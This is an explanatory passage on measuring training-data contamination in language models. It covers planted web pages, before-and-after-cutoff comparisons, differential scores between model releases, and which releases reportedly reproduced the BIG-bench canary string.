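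Archives are the largest source of doubt, because taking a page down in June 2025 doesn't remove copies that Common Crawl made in 2024. The planter can check Common Crawl's public index to see when each page was captured. If B correctly describes several dishes whose pages never appear in the index, the developer probably used another source, such as its own crawler. Nobody outside the company can check a private archive this way.

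Removal can also come too late to affect release B, because a developer may finish collecting B's data before release A is out. In the example, B's cutoff is December 2025, six months after the removal. If it had been April 2025, the removal couldn't have affected B, and equal scores for the two halves would have been uninformative. The planter would have had to wait for release C.

Splitting the dishes also makes each group small. If B gets 10 of 20 kept dishes right and 3 of 20 removed ones, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04. If it gets 8 and 4 right instead, the p-value is 0.30. So with 40 dishes in the first batch, the design can detect only large differences, such as the complete loss of the removed half.

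### Training cutoffs as a natural experiment

The idea of comparing text from before and after a cutoff predates this design. It started with an informal observation about GPT-4 and Codeforces, a programming competition website. Zhang and colleagues recount in their survey of developers' disclosures that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) did this on a larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,378 from after it. The earlier problems had probably been in the models' training data, and the later ones probably hadn't.

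A lower pass rate on the newer problems could mean that they were harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the models had memorised solutions, they should do better on problems that appeared more often, but only on those from before the training cutoff.

The results fit this prediction. For older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised the odds that GPT-4's code passed a test by 4.5%, after allowing for difficulty. For newer problems, the increase was zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the increases were 2.5% for older problems and 1.4% for newer ones, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

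*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) applied a simpler version of the comparison to GPT-4o. The model's success rate on Java programming tasks fell from 52.0% for tasks from before its cutoff to 32.8% for later ones, and in Scala it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less code online, the rate stayed low and stable. These two languages act as rough controls, but their rates had less room to fall because they were already low.

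Neither study assigned its problems to dates at random. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both a model's exposure to problems and its success on them. They also found that the effect of difficulty changed after the cutoff, and they couldn't fully explain why.

A planter who randomly assigns dishes to batches doesn't have this problem. The batches also make a more specific prediction possible, since the break between known and unknown dishes should move as the cutoff moves:

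| Pages online from | Release A, cutoff November 2024 | Release B, cutoff December 2025 | Release C, cutoff January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| June 2025 | Chance | Possible | Possible |
| June 2026 | Chance | Chance | Possible |

If A does better than chance on the second batch, something has gone wrong, such as hidden search or a leaked file. Roberts and colleagues couldn't check whether the break moved from one model to the other because both had the same cutoff, but they recommended releasing test questions in stages.

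The batches also separate the age of a text from the quality of a release. Suppose A gets 18 of 40 dishes right in the first batch, a year and a half after they went online. A year after the second batch goes online, B gets 17 of those 40 dishes right but only 12 in the first batch. B then seems to learn new dishes about as well as A did, so the lower score on the old ones probably comes from their age, for example because some of their pages have disappeared. If B got 12 right in both batches, a general weakness in B would be the simpler explanation. (The gap between 17 and 12 is itself too small to rule out luck, so a real study would need larger batches.)

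### What two models reveal together

So far, the tester has questioned each model separately and then compared the scores. With token probabilities from both models, the tester can compare their predictions directly, which can expose much fainter traces.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, developed this method to study privacy. They define the differential score of a phrase as the total increase in the probabilities of its tokens from the old model to the new one:

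DS = Σ [*P*<sub>new</sub>(token) − *P*<sub>old</sub>(token)]

Each probability depends on the preceding tokens. A common phrase such as "the next day" scores near zero because both models predict it well. A phrase that occurs only in the added text should score much higher.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They then retrained it on the same comments plus 940 newsgroup messages (25,000 tokens) about the Middle East. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. When the researchers searched for continuations of "Turkey", this phrase had the second-highest differential score, which compares the old and new models. When they used the new model alone, the phrase wasn't among the 10,000 most likely results.

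A planter already has a record of the planted facts, so there is no need to search for unknown phrases. The tester can rank each dish's 20 countries by how much their probability rose from A to B, much as in the earlier test that subtracts an older model's loss. For dishes planted after A's cutoff, a high average rank for the planted countries would be good evidence that B trained on the pages or on copies of them. For dishes that A already knew, a small change could mean either that B inherited the knowledge or that it learned the dishes again about equally well.

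Comparing releases can also show what was removed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that if a company deletes a person's data and retrains its model, anyone with both versions may be able to work out what it deleted. In the planter's study, a release trained from scratch without the removed pages should give the countries of those dishes a lower probability than the earlier release did.

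Two releases can differ for many other reasons, including their random starting weights. The researchers found that dividing each increase by the old probability made the score less sensitive to this noise. They also found that the method works less well when a service reveals only some of its predictions, which is a limitation for anyone testing a closed model. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the added messages made up about 0.1% of the retraining data, a far larger share than planted web pages would.

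*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) extends the idea to membership inference. It combines the results of existing probes on the original model and one or more updated versions to identify which examples the developer added in an update. As with any membership inference method, its scores would still need to be compared with those for withheld text.

### Models from different developers

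A planter may also test models from several companies. If five of the models can describe the same dishes, the results are not five separate confirmations, because the companies may have trained on the same Common Crawl snapshots or on datasets made from them.

Cooper and colleagues found such overlap among the seven largest models in their study, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. All seven had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the web.

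The models also share any luck in which country each dish was assigned. Suppose the computer happened to assign Italy to several dishes with Italian-sounding names. Most models would lean towards Italy for those dishes, so all of them would score a little too high. Each model's p-value is still valid on its own, but multiplying five of them would greatly overstate the evidence. It is better to average each dish's score across the five models and then run a single test on the 40 averages. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* similarly recommends treating the task as the unit when estimating uncertainty for paired tasks in general.

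Differences between developers can be more informative than agreement. If one company's model can describe only the dishes whose pages are still online, and another's can also describe dishes whose pages have been removed, the second company is probably using older data. But its model may just be better at recalling rare facts, so the obscure real items are needed here too.

### Testing a release before it disappears

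Developers of closed models eventually withdraw old releases. The planter can then no longer try a better prompt on release A or check an odd answer, so the baseline needs to be complete before then. Retirement dates can change, so it makes sense to check the developer's current schedule when adding a release to the table and again before each round of tests.

The record should also include the exact version name, not just the product's name. For example, Roberts and colleagues tested the OpenAI versions named gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301.

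For each release, the tester should save the full text of every answer, including refusals, along with the prompts, settings and dates. If the tester saved only "right" or "wrong", they could not apply a new scoring rule later or check whether B repeats A's mistakes. If the interface provides token probabilities, the tester should save those for all 20 countries, not just the planted one.

The baseline should also include dishes that aren't online yet. In the example, the tester can ask release A about the second batch before publishing it. The questions reveal the dishes' names to the developer but not their countries. The answers show what A would guess without any planted pages, which the tester can't find out once A is gone.

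When release B comes out, the tester should question A again in the same week, if it's still available. A dated version is supposed to stay the same, so its score should match the old one apart from random variation. If A got 18 dishes right last year and gets 11 now, the service around the model has probably changed, for example by adding a hidden instruction or a stricter filter. If B gets 12, the fair comparison is then with A's current 11, not last year's 18.

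Open models avoid most of these difficulties because a tester can download the weights and keep them. Cooper and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 for a later version of their paper, using a different number format for the weights. The results changed slightly, but the conclusions stayed the same. A planter who includes at least one series of open models can test every release in it with a new question years later.

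## The BIG-bench canary across releases from several developers

BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, has a canary string in its files that no model was meant to learn. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have reportedly produced the string when asked for it. This is probably the longest public record of one planted text across releases.

### A string meant to keep text out

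A model trained on a test's answers can score well without having the skill the test measures. Every BIG-bench file therefore contains the same string, so that a developer can search a crawl for it and drop every document that has it, without knowing what the tests look like. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that the string can also reveal afterwards that a model trained on the tests.

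*BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for test designers, recommends canary strings both for filtering test data out of training sets and for detecting whether a model was trained on that data. In practice, detection depends on some filtering having failed, because if every developer filtered on the string, no model would learn it.

*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, another version of the Codeforces study by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, points out that the scheme works only if developers know about the string and choose to filter out text that contains it. *BetterBench* suggests that test designers instead encrypt the files and publish the key. Compressing them isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

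The string soon spread beyond BIG-bench. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, many other benchmarks built their own canaries by adding characters to the original. A developer who filters for the BIG-bench string therefore removes those benchmarks' files as well, even without having heard of the benchmarks. People who blog about AI evaluations also put the string in their posts. Both practices help with filtering, but they have increased the number of copies online for years.

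Other researchers use their own canary strings for text that they fear could teach later models bad behaviour. In one case, a researcher posted about 250,000 experiment transcripts online without a canary and added one later. Any copies that crawlers had already saved would lack it.

### Thirty-two digits

The BIG-bench string is a GUID, an identifier that software generates so that no two are ever likely to be the same. It has 32 hexadecimal digits, each of which can take 16 values (0 to 9 and a to f), so the number of possible strings is:

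16<sup>32</sup> = 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>

The most common kind of GUID fixes six of its 128 bits, which leaves about 5.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> possibilities. If ten billion people each got a billion different guesses from a chatbot, the chance that any guess matched would be about two in a billion billion. A guess at just the first eight digits would match about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A tester who gets the whole string from a model can therefore rule out guessing without withheld controls.

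Some newer canaries are easier to guess. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a 28-character token, but 22 of those characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and hyphens, which a model that has seen other canaries could guess. The remaining six hexadecimal digits have about 16.8 million possible values, enough to make a single lucky guess very unlikely but far fewer than a GUID has.

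The benchmark does have something that the informal tests of the BIG-bench string lack, a written rule for deciding what counts as a match. Its maintainers first look for the exact token, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. They then look for near misses by sliding a window along the model's output and calculating:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

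A model that guessed the readable part and got all six digits wrong would score 22/28, or about 0.79. A threshold at or below that would flag models that had never seen the token, so scoring only the random digits would be safer.

*AgentFairBench* also attaches the same token to its public files and its private questions. The token is meant to show that the private questions leaked if a model produces it and the model's developer never had access to the public files. But an outsider can hardly establish that a developer never crawled a public repository. Two different tokens would have made it much easier to tell which part had leaked.

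### Which releases produced it

The table lists the releases for which somebody has reported a correct answer.

| Release | Released | Reported by | Prompts | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), for the base model; *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* | Not given | Not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* | Not given | Not given |
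| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | jmason.ie, in October 2024; *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | One tester, in a single informal session | Three questions, the last asking for the string | Thought to be off |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* | Not given | Not given |

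Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2026 release.

Most of these reports give only the result. The entry on jmason.ie, a link blog, repeats someone else's findings. It doesn't specify which Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the string, although Anthropic released two models under that name in 2024. Its GPT-4 result is for the base model, not the chat version that most people used.

The missing search settings matter more than the missing prompts. Since the string can't be guessed, a positive result is meaningful with almost any prompt that doesn't contain it. But the string is on many web pages, and a chatbot with search could copy it from one of them. Search is an unlikely explanation for the GPT-4 base model, which only continues text. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, readers have to trust that the testers switched search off.

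### Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini

The tester of Llama 3.1 405B left a fuller account. The tester first tried Meta's own app, which looked the answer up on the web after the second question. That result showed only that the app could find a public string. The tester then moved to LMSYS, a site where people can chat with models from many developers, hoping the model would have no access to search there.

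On LMSYS, the tester asked Llama what a canary string is, then whether it knew about the one in BIG-bench. Llama replied that it had heard of canary strings but had no specific knowledge of this one. The tester suggested that it might know the value and asked it to try, and it produced the correct string, so a test that stopped after the second question would have missed that Llama could produce the string.

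The same tester put the questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its reply seemed muddled about what BIG-bench was and gave a ten-digit hexadecimal number ending in "C0FFEE", an old programmers' joke. A web search for the number found nothing. Further attempts suggested that the problem was the tester's capitalisation, "BIG-BENCH". The model never recognised that spelling in about six tries, but it usually recognised the official one, "BIG-bench".

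"BENCH" and "bench" are different tokens, so the capitals may have given the model a much weaker cue, although Llama succeeded despite them. A test for an invented dish should therefore use its name exactly as it appears on the planted pages.

Even with the right capitals, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong purpose for the string, and the tester doesn't report that the model ever produced the value. The tester made only a few attempts and had no positive control, so this is weak evidence that the string was missing from the model's training data.

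### Does the string show training on the tests?

OpenAI says in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training set. It discovered this during a contamination check and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The dates are consistent with OpenAI's account, because contributors were already adding tests to BIG-bench's public repository in 2021, before GPT-4's main training cutoff in September of that year.

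According to jmason.ie, GPT-4's base model also perfectly recalled large parts of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. One of these, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, also exists as a separate public dataset, so the model may have learned some of that material elsewhere. Still, GPT-4 is the only release in the table with public evidence that the files were in the training data, that the model retained some of them, and that it could produce them.

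For the other releases, the only evidence is the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* treats it as a sign that developers are training on benchmark data. Dave Orr, who works at Google DeepMind, has confirmed that Google searches for the contents of benchmarks instead of filtering on canary strings. The post argues that this is weaker because Google can't search for questions from a benchmark it hasn't thought of, whereas filtering on the string would catch any file that contains it. The post also raises concerns about blog posts in which a model works through test questions, and about web discussions of a single question, such as ornithologists debating one about hummingbirds.

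Orr, speaking only for Gemini, replies that Google's method is stricter. It is meant to remove any text that includes benchmark questions, with or without a canary, so it should catch both the blog posts and the ornithologists' text. He calls it imperfect but pretty good, and says he would use both methods if it were up to him.

He has a good point about copies that have lost their label. If somebody pastes a BIG-bench question into a forum without the string, a filter that looks for the string will keep the page. But how well a content filter works depends on how it measures overlap. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* describes one from 2021 that compares the runs of 13 consecutive tokens in a training document with those in a test document:

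overlap = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either document)

That filter removes a training document if the overlap is above 0.8. Suppose a 1,000-token forum page quotes a 60-token hummingbird question in full. The page contains 988 runs of 13 tokens, including all 48 from the question, so the overlap is 48/988, or about 0.05, and the filter would keep the page. If Google's filter removes such a page, it must use a different rule, perhaps one that removes a page for any long match.

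Outsiders can't check Orr's account, but it is consistent with Gemini's ability to produce the string. If Google removes the test questions but doesn't filter for the string, its training data will still include posts that mention the string without quoting any questions, and Gemini could learn it from those alone. Gemini's output does show that Google hasn't removed every document containing the string, but Google doesn't claim to have done so.

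Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that the company filters on canaries. If so, some text containing the string got past the filter, perhaps because a line break split the string. The post doesn't speculate about how this happened, and the public information doesn't settle it.

Asking a model to reproduce the test examples is a better way to find out whether it trained on them than asking for the canary string. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos et al., 2023) proposes giving a model several consecutive examples from a benchmark and checking whether it writes out the next one. It measures contamination as the share of examples the model reproduces. Unlike the canary string, this measure would distinguish a model that trained on the benchmark files from one that trained only on posts about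 them.

### Why the reports give no decay rate

If the reports are right and search was off, the string meets the definition of persistence. Anthropic's models produced it in 2024 and again in late 2025, and there is almost no chance of a model producing it by accident. Shared weights can't explain why it appeared in models from four companies, since each company trained its own, so the string was probably in each company's training data. But this doesn't show that the copies in the original BIG-bench files have had a lasting effect. Claude Opus 4.5 may have learned the string entirely from pages that didn't exist when Anthropic trained Claude 3 Opus.

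Fading can be hidden if the number of copies grows with the training data. Suppose one model trains on a trillion tokens that include 1,000 copies of the string, and a later model of the same size trains on 15 trillion tokens that include 15,000 copies. The string appears once per billion tokens in both cases. If memory depends on that share, as the *Hubble* experiments suggest for models of a fixed size, the two models will know the string about equally well, and a tester might conclude that nothing had faded. If the number of copies had stayed at 1,000, the string would have appeared once per 15 billion tokens, and the later model might have failed the test.

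A yes-or-no test also hides most changes in how strongly models have memorized the canary, because a model trained on barely enough copies to reproduce it gives the same result as one trained on ten times as many. People are presumably more likely to post about a model that reproduces the canary than about one that doesn't. The table has no entry between July 2024 and November 2025, and we can't tell whether the releases in that gap failed to reproduce the canary or nobody tested them.

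Controls could still be made for open models such as the Llama series. A tester could generate 999 new GUIDs in the same format and compare each release's loss on them with its loss on the BIG-bench string. If the original GUID was random, the new ones are fair controls even though nobody set them aside at the time. The comparison would show how strongly each release has memorized the string, rather than just whether it has.

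Testing for the BIG-bench canary across releases still wouldn't give a decay rate, because the tester can't go back and hold the number of copies constant. Counting the copies in each year's Common Crawl would help, though developers' own crawls and filters would remain unknown. To measure fading, a tester would need to plant new strings on a fixed number of pages. Those pages shouldn't include the BIG-bench string, since a developer who filters on it would discard them.
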